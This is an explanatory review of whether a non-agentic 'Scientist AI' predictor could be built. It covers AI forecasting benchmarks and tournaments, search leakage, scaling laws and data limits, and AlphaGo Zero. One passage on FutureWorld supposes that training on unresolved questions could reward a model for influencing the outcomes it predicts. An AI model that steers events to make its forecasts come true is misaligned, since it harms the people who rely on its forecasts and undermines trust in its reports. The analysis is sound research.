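Scoring well on BrainBench may not require knowing much about brains. A model that predicts abstracts learns what neuroscientists tend to publish, including any bias towards positive results, and BrainBench counts the published result as correct even if other laboratories cannot repeat it. Scientist AI would have to distinguish "the journal reported X" from "X is true", and BrainBench cannot test whether it does.

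Later work covers other fields. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans, and its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured ones. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) compared a model with experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. Their model, which was trained on published results and could look up papers, was right 64% of the time on language-processing ideas, against 49% for the experts. In both studies the underlying model had already learned from human ratings, so neither result is free of human annotation. Choosing between two given ideas is also easier than coming up with a good one.

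### AI against professional forecasters

Forecasting world events is the closest existing test of a general question answerer, since the questions come in ordinary language and can be about almost anything. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI programs ("bots") and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions at the same time. The site hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores for the combined forecasts of the leading bots against those of the professionals:

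| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The scores are logarithmic. A deficit of 20 points means roughly that the bots gave 18% less probability than the professionals to what actually happened, and a deficit of 0.3 means 0.3% less. The bots had therefore almost caught up as a team by summer 2026. But they were not superhuman, because four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Luck affects individual rankings, but Metaculus found nine professionals ahead of every bot in spring, so the bots were fairly clearly gaining on them.

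*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot called laertes led the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open competition, on 20 August, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places.

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a continuously updated benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, where AI had previously lagged. AI had already matched superforecasters in May on questions generated from data series such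 as share prices. These questions depend more on looking things up.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so ForecastBench has to extrapolate their performance to newer questions. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

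What may be a more serious problem with the market questions, raised by Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*, is that ForecastBench gives participants the current market price, so a system can do well by copying it. Of 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, 442 scored worse than that price, and after correcting for the number of comparisons, Dominus found none that beat it by more than chance could explain. The Metaculus tournaments are better evidence of parity, since both sides faced the same questions and the bots could not copy the professionals.

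People can forecast better than the market price, however. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared superforecasters with the prediction market Polymarket on 16 races, using forecasts from the day before the election. It used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska, and superforecasters would also be ahead if she lost. Sixteen races on one day share a national trend, so this is only weak evidence that superforecasters beat markets in general.

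### What a model knows and what it looks up

The bots in these tournaments are language models inside large scaffolds. GreeneiBot2, the best bot in spring 2026, runs several searches in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, and combines the results of multiple runs, according to its maker. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) cites an estimate that such scaffolds are worth about nine months of model progress.

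Models forecast poorly without search results. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions every two days, then gave the stored results to several models after the events. Without the results, the models had Brier scores between 0.258 and 0.300, worse than forecasting 50% every time. With them, the models scored between 0.208 and 0.244, still worse than the market's 0.176.

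Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, found somewhat better results on 287 questions. Their index converts to a Brier score of about 0.20 for the best model without search and about 0.17 for the best with search. Many of their questions concerned scheduled releases of statistics and company earnings, where past values are a useful guide. Tao and colleagues had excluded questions on which the market gave one outcome more than a 90% chance, so their remaining questions were probably harder.

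The two benchmarks also give different results for how models compare with the market. On the 54 questions with a Polymarket price, six of Wang and colleagues' eight models scored close to the market, and the best three scored slightly above it. Their models could run their own searches, with up to 100 tool calls per question, whereas Tao and colleagues' models worked from a fixed file of search results. That difference could matter a great deal, because when Tao and colleagues examined the forecasts that trailed the market most, they attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing information as to misreading. Switching from one search service to another changed a model's score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst of the four models they ranked.

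A system can benefit from search without its predictor doing the searching. In *ForecastGym* the model only reads a file and returns a probability, and a Predictor could receive such a file as context. Something still has to choose what to search for, and the quality of the forecast depends heavily on that choice.

### Training on what happened

Forecasting models can be trained without human annotation because later events show which forecasts were right. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, this way in *Future-as-Label*. They used news published up to a certain date to generate 5,120 yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. For each question the model wrote four separate lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability. A second model, which they did not train, read later news and determined the outcome.

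The reward was log loss with its sign reversed, and training made a line of reasoning more likely if its forecast scored above the average of the four. If the forecasts are 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% and the event happens, the reasoning behind the first two becomes more likely. A single question can reward overconfidence, but over many questions an honest probability has the best expected score.

Training on outcomes improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. A model seven times larger without this training scored 0.211. Nobody labelled the outcomes by hand, but Qwen3-32B's earlier training had included human preferences. The experiment therefore shows what outcomes can add to such a model, but doesn't test training on them from scratch.

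Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, describes a similar experiment with about 10,000 questions. Research agents wrote a briefing on each question, which the model being trained used to make a forecast. On a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general-purpose models tested. Without the briefings and Mantic's forecasting tools, it gained only 3 points. The test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, but the training questions extended to December 2025, so the model may have learned something about how the test period turned out, which would exaggerate the gain.

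Other projects also train the model to search. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to search a dated news archive and forecast the same event at several dates before it resolved. Training reduced its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 (on a scale from 0 to 2) on questions that often had more than two answers. They also show that a forecaster's avoidable error has two parts, an information gap and a reporting gap.

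For example, suppose a model's search results justify a forecast of 60%, but it reports 70%. One more article would justify either 90% or 30%, and the two are equally likely. The expected Brier score is then

$$\underbrace{0.15}_{\text{unpredictable}} + \underbrace{0.09}_{\text{information gap}} + \underbrace{0.01}_{\text{reporting gap}} = 0.25.$$

Better reasoning about the same evidence can remove only the 0.01, and finding the article removes another 0.09. Nothing in the public record resolves the remaining 0.15 of uncertainty, so it limits how well any forecaster can do on this question.

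Details of the training method can make a model's probabilities less accurate. A common form of reinforcement learning divides each reward by how much rewards vary within a group of answers to the same question. Ye and colleagues prove that this can push forecasts away from the correct probabilities. If the correct probability is 60%, but scores vary half as much when the event happens as when it doesn't, training moves the forecast towards 75%. In their experiments, this made the probabilities worse but barely changed how often the likeliest answer was right, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

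Training on past outcomes is compatible with consequence invariance. But *FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model on questions that are still open and rewards it once they resolve. The model's accuracy generally improved over eight days of training. If people acted on the forecasts before the questions resolved, this method could start to reward the model for influencing outcomes. Training a model to search is also a step towards agency, even when the only reward is for accuracy.

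*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) considers market prices as a training target. Prices are available before an event resolves, but they are human judgements, so a model that matched them perfectly would be only as good as the market. Traders don't set prices to train models, so the prices are not human annotation, but training a model to match them still limits it in the same way as training it to imitate people.

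### Keeping the answers out

Tests and training on past events are only valid if the model can't see the outcomes. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions. For 41% of them, at least one page that passed the filter revealed the answer. One such page was a missile database first published in 2017 that its owners had kept updating. Another was a 2016 article with a sidebar of current headlines. A model's Brier score was 0.11 when it used leaked pages that contained strong hints or the answer itself, compared with 0.24 when it used pages without leaks. That difference is larger than any training gain reported above for yes-or-no questions.

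Leaks can also come from the model's memory. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) argues that telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work. Researchers therefore use events that happened after the model's training data end. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) measured how much each claim in a model's reasoning affected its forecast. Even on such recent events, claims from leaked web pages accounted for 17–19% of the total influence when the model used date-filtered search. Checking every claim's date reduced this to 3–4%.

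Tao and colleagues avoid leaks by storing search results while the questions are still open. Wang and colleagues combine a news archive captured before the forecast date with live web pages. Another model screens the live pages without seeing the question or its answer, and it withheld 16% of them. The archive alone produced about four fifths of the improvement from search, so leaks can't explain most of that improvement. *OracleProto* (2026) found that 1.37% of search results still leaked after its filtering.

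Even a small leak of later information can affect a close comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews an earlier claim that an AI system had matched superforecasters on past questions. The system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median was 0.111, but about 1.65% of the system's search results contained leaks, which could easily account for the 0.003 difference. The tournaments on open questions don't have this weakness. Scientist AI's training data would record the date of each source, which should make later evidence easier to hold back, but an old page updated with new text would still carry the wrong date.

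### Where forecasts run out

Some public facts are missing from the text that search engines index. In one of Tao and colleagues' cases, every search service returned projections that an album would sell at most 46,000 units in its first week. Market traders put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. The traders probably had sales or streaming data that even a better reader could not have obtained from the same articles.

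The record can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which every published projection overestimated a film's opening. The models retrieved those projections, treated the few dissenting views as unlikely, and overestimated the opening too. With or without search, the models averaged worse than a constant forecast of 50% on about a quarter of the questions.

Rare events are hard to learn from even when the record is accurate. If the true chance of a disaster is 2% and a model predicts 1%, its expected Brier score is worse by only 0.0001, a hundredth of the penalty for predicting 50% when the true chance is 60%. Under log loss, the first error gets about a fifth of the penalty for the second. Mantic nevertheless chose the Brier score because it made training more stable. A guardrail that must distinguish a small risk from one twice as large would need something better than the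 Brier score. It would also have few examples to learn from, since a hundred resolved questions with a 1% or 2% chance of disaster would contain only one or two disasters.

Finally, no outcome settles many of the questions people most want to ask, such as whether sanctions shortened a war or whether a different vaccine policy would have saved more lives. Tao and colleagues removed questions with vague rules, Wang and colleagues dropped those whose outcome they could not establish, and Turtel and colleagues discarded those that their second model could not resolve with confidence. These exclusions are sensible for a benchmark, but they mean that the forecasting scores cover only questions with a clear answer within weeks or months. A model could match superforecasters on all of them while being badly wrong about what caused the events it predicted.

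## What do scaling laws say about the limits of prediction?

A forecast of a single event stops improving once the record holds no more evidence about the outcome. Text prediction in general has a similar limit, which researchers have tried to measure. A language model's log loss falls predictably as developers enlarge the network and train it on more text, so researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the losses of small models and extrapolate to larger ones.

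### The formula and its floor

The best-known version comes from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They fitted the final losses with

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

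where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Their constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The loss is in nats per token. Nats use natural logarithms where bits use base 2, so one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The term with $A$ is the loss added by the network's finite size, since even a perfectly trained network with $N$ parameters predicts less well than the best possible predictor. The term with $B$ is the loss added by finite training, in which the network makes one pass over a sample of $D$ tokens. $E$ is the loss that remains when both the network and the data are infinite. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats.

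Most of that loss is floor. With much more text, the data term shrinks further:

$$\frac{410.7}{(10^{13})^{0.28}} \approx 0.09, \qquad \frac{410.7}{(10^{14})^{0.28}} \approx 0.05.$$

Going from 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens therefore lowers the loss by only about 0.045 nats, or 2.5%.

These constants were somewhat wrong because the original fitting program stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed, and the published exponents were rounded too coarsely. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They got a higher floor, 1.82, and a data term that falls faster ($B = 2085$, $\beta = 0.366$). With their constants, the data term is 0.037 nats at 10 trillion tokens and 0.016 at 100 trillion.

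The form of the formula is not settled either. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified law that, on one set of training runs, cut the error in extrapolating to larger networks by about two thirds and to more data by more than half. It did little better than the original law on the furthest extrapolations. The second decimal place of a loss predicted for 100 trillion tokens is therefore not very reliable.

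Hoffmann and colleagues interpret $E$ as the entropy of natural text, meaning the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even for an ideal predictor. It corresponds to the 0.88 bits of uncertainty that remained for the forecaster who knew only the month. An ideal predictor still could not know which name a novelist will pick for a new character, or what temperature the next line of a log will record.

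This definition does not refer to human ability. A predictor at the floor would identify the murderer in every mystery as confidently as the clues allow, and would predict the results of every experiment as well as anyone could from the description of the method. Human loss is well above $E$, since even the smallest GPT-2 seemed to predict better than people did in the comparison by Shlegeris and colleagues. Models' improvement did not slow when they passed human level.

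The fitted $E$ may also be higher than the true unpredictability of text. The network in the factoring experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues missed most of a pattern that an ideal predictor would have found. If every network in a study fails in the same way, the curve flattens too high, and the fitted $E$ includes the missed pattern. The constant is therefore specific to one family of networks and one way of training them, and a better method could reach a loss below it.

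### What a few hundredths of a nat are worth

A gap of 0.05 nats per token is only about 3% of a loss of 1.8, but it adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. The better model therefore gives the actual text a probability $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, times as high.

Solving the murder mystery was worth only 2.4 bits, or 1.7 nats. Over a novel of perhaps 130,000 tokens, a gap of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 6,500 nats, equal to nearly 4,000 deductions of that size. But the formula does not separate the part of the gap due to deduction from the part due to phrasing.

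Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, used this accumulation to estimate how much computing human-level performance might need. Their research group, Epoch, published the method, which became known as the direct approach. It starts with a judge who reads a text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. If a person wrote it, each token gives an ideal judge, on average, an amount of evidence for that equal to the model's loss minus $E$.

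Suppose the judge starts with even odds and stops on reaching 90% confidence either way. That takes $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ nats of evidence. The judge stops on the correct side nine times in ten and on the wrong side once, so the average evidence at the end is 0.8 × 2.2. With a gap of 0.05 nats per token, the judge needs

$$\frac{0.8 \times 2.2}{0.05} \approx 35 \text{ tokens}.$$

A human judge misses most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu included a "slowdown" factor, which they guessed is between about 10 and 290. At a slowdown of 50, the judge needs about 1,760 tokens, the length of a blog post. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* explains that halving the gap doubles the number of tokens the judge needs.

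For a model to pass for a scientist over a paper of 10,000 tokens, the gap has to shrink to about 0.009 nats. With the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, and the combination of network size and data that minimizes computation, this would take about $4 \times 10^{17}$ tokens and $10^{33}$ arithmetic operations. With the re-estimated constants, it would take about $4 \times 10^{15}$ tokens and $6 \times 10^{30}$ operations. A modest correction to a curve fitted on small models thus changes the estimated number of operations by a factor of about 200, and uncertainty about the slowdown makes the estimate less certain still.

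Even an exact answer would give only an upper bound on the computing needed. If an expert cannot tell a model's papers from those of scientists, the model must be at least roughly as competent as the scientists, but a model can also be competent when its work is easy to tell apart from theirs. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a program that is excellent at Go but plays in a recognisably inhuman style. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on computing, and suggests that the paper it reviews should have made this clearer. The method puts no upper limit on ability, since a superhuman system might be very easy to tell from a person precisely because it is better.

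### How much text is left

The gains that scaling laws predict from more data depend on that data being available. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training sets with the stock of public text written by people. It forecast that training sets would reach the size of that stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained models on more text than the compute-optimal combination of model size and data requires.

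The first year of that window is nearly over, and developers have been training on more than that. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put the excess at up to 100-fold for leading models. Developers do this because a smaller network trained on more text is cheaper to run. Patel and Han describe training sets of hundreds of trillions of tokens. It is not clear from public information whether the largest companies have now used nearly all the data worth using, and Patel and Han treat this as an open question.

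Demand for training text is growing much faster than supply, though the current level of scarcity is less clear. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives figures of about 3% annual growth for web text and fourfold annual growth for the computing used in pretraining. Hoffmann and colleagues found that network size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a fourfold increase in computing each year doubles the demand for text. Growth in computing shows little sign of stopping. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

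Better selection has so far compensated for much of this. Patel and Han trained small models with each year's published methods on each year's public datasets, from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 dataset was a filtered set of about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. The later ones drew on scrapes of the whole web and used classifiers trained to pick out text that improves a model. However, nobody can filter a fixed stock of text indefinitely, and Patel and Han suspect that selection matters less for large networks, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

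Scientist AI would face the same shortage, because contextualization creates no new evidence about the world. The stock estimated by Villalobos and colleagues excludes some data a Predictor could learn from, such as weather records and telescope images. Synthetic text could also supplement that stock, but it is unclear where the new information would come from.

### Fixed data, unlimited computing

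Under the formula, a model limited to 100 trillion training tokens would stay at least 0.05 nats above the floor (0.016 with the newer constants), no matter how large it was. This may not be a true ceiling, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the data term to models that saw each token only once, so the term may not measure everything that can be learned from those tokens.

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go when the amount of text is fixed and computing is unlimited. They used only 200 million tokens of web text so that they could use far more computing per token than developers do in practice. They first tried the usual response to a shortage of text, which is to train a larger network on the same text repeatedly. This soon stopped working. After too many passes the network overfitted, meaning that it memorised its training text and became worse at predicting new text.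 A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss from this approach was 3.75 nats.

Their first remedy was stronger regularisation, which discourages memorising. They used weight decay, which continually shrinks the network's internal numbers towards zero, so that mainly patterns that recur in the text can keep them large. The best setting was up to 30 times stronger than standard practice. With it, larger networks were always better, and the losses followed

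$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. The limit of 3.43 is a fairly safe extrapolation, since the formula puts the largest network they trained within 0.04 nats of it.

The second remedy was an ensemble. Kim and colleagues trained several networks on the same text, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data, and combined their predictions. Together, only three networks of 300 million parameters each beat the limit for a single network of any size. One explanation is that a single network tends to rely on one of several clues that would each be enough to make the prediction, while separately trained networks rely on different ones. The method resembles the averaging over theories that Scientist AI's designers want, though networks that differ by chance are a much cruder sample than draws from a Bayesian posterior.

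| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss (nats per token) | Data the standard method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: repeat the text, enlarge the network | 3.75 | – |
| Strong regularisation, unlimited network size | 3.43 (estimated) | 2.29 times as much |
| Strong regularisation, unlimited size and unlimited ensemble | 3.17 (estimated) | 5.17 times as much |

The last row is less certain because it extrapolates both the number of networks and their size. The best ensemble actually trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters, performed as well as training on 3.75 times as much data would.

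Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, but a single network can keep most of their gains. One network of 300 million parameters, trained partly on text that an ensemble of eight models had generated, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

The lower loss also improved performance on tasks. Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B, an existing base model, on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single model trained in the ordinary way on the whole collection averaged 39.2%.

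So the first estimate of a data ceiling was too pessimistic, because it was based on an inefficient use of the data. The size of the correction at a realistic scale is unknown. When Kim and colleagues repeated the pretraining experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the loss for all three methods fell at nearly the same rate towards nearly the same floor, between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. This implies a constant advantage of about fivefold in data efficiency, but 100 trillion tokens is about 60,000 times more than they tested. If demand for text doubles every year, a fivefold advantage lasts a little over two years.

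### Has pretraining stopped paying off?

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the losses of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. It is the best evidence on whether pretraining had reached a plateau, as some observers thought during 2025 because most visible progress came from reinforcement learning and better scaffolds. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. As the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 40% to 47%.

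All of these losses are below the floor of 1.69. This is possible because OpenAI tested the models on its own program code, which is much more predictable than prose. Chinchilla, for example, had a loss of 0.34 bits per byte on code and 0.67 on ordinary web pages. The floor depends on the kind of text, and nobody knows what it is for OpenAI's code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of this measure.

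Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses, which suggests that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. Pretraining gains at OpenAI therefore slowed for nearly three years and have since sped up.

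The reason for the jump is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. If so, the steep line is a temporary catch-up. GPT-4.5's low loss fits this explanation, since it shows that a larger network could already do better. The published data points would also fit a lasting acceleration, perhaps caused by AI contributing to the research, and there are too few of them to tell which explanation is right.

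The measurements also have flaws. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer and OpenAI did not correct for that, each token was harder to predict, and the flat part of the curve would understate real progress. The tokenizer change could not explain the fall in 2026, which came later.

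Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the loss curve of Anthropic's models, which also falls over time. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka had argued through 2025 that pretraining was merely getting less attention, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's data as confirmation. He would still like to see the same losses plotted against the computing used. That plot would be more informative about returns, because falling loss over time shows that pretraining still works but not how much computing each further improvement requires.

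The mathematical results also show how loose the direct approach's bound is. The largest training runs in early 2023 used about $10^{25}$ operations. If that number grew fourfold each year, it would reach roughly $2 \times 10^{27}$ by late 2026, thousands of times less than even the lower estimate for training a model to write papers that pass as a scientist's.

### From loss to skills

Pachocki extrapolates that "further transformative capabilities" will appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, and adds that he does not know what they will be. His caution is justified, because a skill can appear with almost no change in the average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 10% to giving it 99%. Its average loss falls by

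$$\frac{\ln(0.99/0.10)}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0002 \text{ nats}.$$

A model can learn arithmetic without a visible change in its loss curve, and two models with equal losses may have learned quite different things.

Training after the base model further weakens the link between pretraining loss and capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this effect for open-weight models. Among reasoning models with the same base-model loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). A system that can't use such training may miss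 these gains, although some of them probably came from better use of compute when answering.

Losses per token from different companies' models are not comparable without a correction for differences between their tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's tokenizer divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models each have a total loss of 1,300 nats on the same passage, they predict it equally well. But if one tokenizer divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, the models' losses per token are 1.00 and 0.81.

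Forecasts are more accurate when they concern a specific benchmark. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that researchers have considered predictions of task performance unreliable. They fit benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget, without using loss as an intermediate step. When the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law on several popular benchmarks.

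The logarithm of the success rate might be the right thing to plot because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. If a model has to get 20 tokens in a row right and gives each correct token a probability of 0.90, it succeeds 12% of the time. At 0.99, it succeeds 82% of the time. The success rate appears to jump, while its logarithm, which is the total log loss on the answer with the sign reversed, changes smoothly. But this kind of forecast needs an existing test that smaller models sometimes pass. For an ability that no model has yet shown, such as finding a result that no scientist has found, there are no scores to fit a curve to.

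## Can more computing make up for missing data and labels?

Scaling laws describe networks that learn from observed text, and such a network eventually stops improving if the text runs out. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that this limit would not apply to Scientist AI. Its question-answering network would learn mainly from examples that its own world model generates, so "scaling is only limited by computation, not by data." If they are right, a shortage of text or labels need not limit a non-agentic system's performance, because more computing could always improve its answers.

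### A short theory and unlimited practice

Describing how some part of the world works usually takes far less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, yet nobody can compute perfect play, and strong play takes a large neural network. The equations of physics are also short, but deriving a molecule's properties from them takes simulations that need a lot of computing.

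A learner would then need real observations only to identify the right theory. Suppose the theory is 10,000 bits long, about 200 words of plain text. Singling it out from all the others of that length takes at least 10,000 yes-or-no observations, since each can at best halve the number of candidates. Real observations are less informative, but even a million would be far fewer than language models are trained on. Once the system has the theory, it can simulate as many cases as its computers allow and train the network on them. The training penalty measures how far the network's answers are from what the theories imply, so more computing can keep improving the network until its answers match.

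Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that people write about as well as ChatGPT after reading far less, and that all the world's scientific publications contain much less text than the training sets of language models. The comparison with people is only suggestive, because people also learn from years of seeing and handling things.

The bigger difficulty is that the premise suits general laws better than particular facts. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying up to 2 bits of information, and no short law predicts them. A system that answers medical questions needs some of that information, and somebody has to measure it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues themselves say the system needs about as much real-world information as its leading theories contain, so the claim gets weaker as those theories get longer.

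Limited computing also makes the useful theories longer in total. The same paper explains that a system would not have enough computing power to apply quantum physics to a large molecule, so it would rely on approximate theories from chemistry, and on biology for still larger systems. These theories take little computing to use, but each covers less, so a system needs many of them and needs data to establish each one.

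### What AlphaGo Zero did without human games

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use Go as an example, which is a good test because DeepMind trained the same kind of network with and without human data. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. For each position, its network estimates how good each move is and who will win. A search program uses these estimates to explore 1,600 continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network alone. After each batch of games, the network is trained to predict both the moves the search selected and the eventual winners, which makes the next search stronger.

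The first version started from random play and trained for three days, playing 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, playing them one at a time would have taken about 12 years, so DeepMind ran many games at once.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted 60.4% of them correctly, a record at the time, and was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting who would win professional games. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

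A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. In a tournament with five seconds a move, the programs had these ratings, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

| Program | Learned from human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes, before self-play | 4,858 |
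| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master is the closest comparison, since it used the same architecture and learning method but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. Master also used some hand-designed features, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, but those games clearly weren't necessary for strong play. Computing during play also mattered, because AlphaGo Zero's rating was more than 2,000 Elo points lower without search.

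In Go, computing replaced human data completely, but Silver and colleagues gave the program perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games. If they had entered the wrong number of compensation points for White, the program would have become excellent at a slightly different game, and more self-play would not have revealed the mistake. Scientists, however, have to discover the rules of whatever they study. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn of a similar problem in which a system that relies on one slightly wrong model finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model. For this reason, they want the system to keep considering several theories.

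The next step was much harder, as protein folding shows. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) suggested that similar techniques might solve this problem. Physicists already knew the equations for how atoms in a protein interact, but AlphaFold 2, the system that succeeded, still had to learn from measured structures.

Self-play also had the goal of winning. Each finished game gave a reward of +1 or −1, and a new version of the network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games. Without a player that looks for good moves, the rules of Go would generate mostly random games, and a predictor trained on those would learn little about good play.

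This matters less for non-agentic systems than it might seem, because the network was trained to predict. The search program searched through possible moves, and a scaffold could do the same. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero dropped the contest between old and new versions and still reached superhuman strength. But the goal of the search is known in Go, while a system studying the world has to decide which of countless possible simulations are worth running.

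### Two kinds of error

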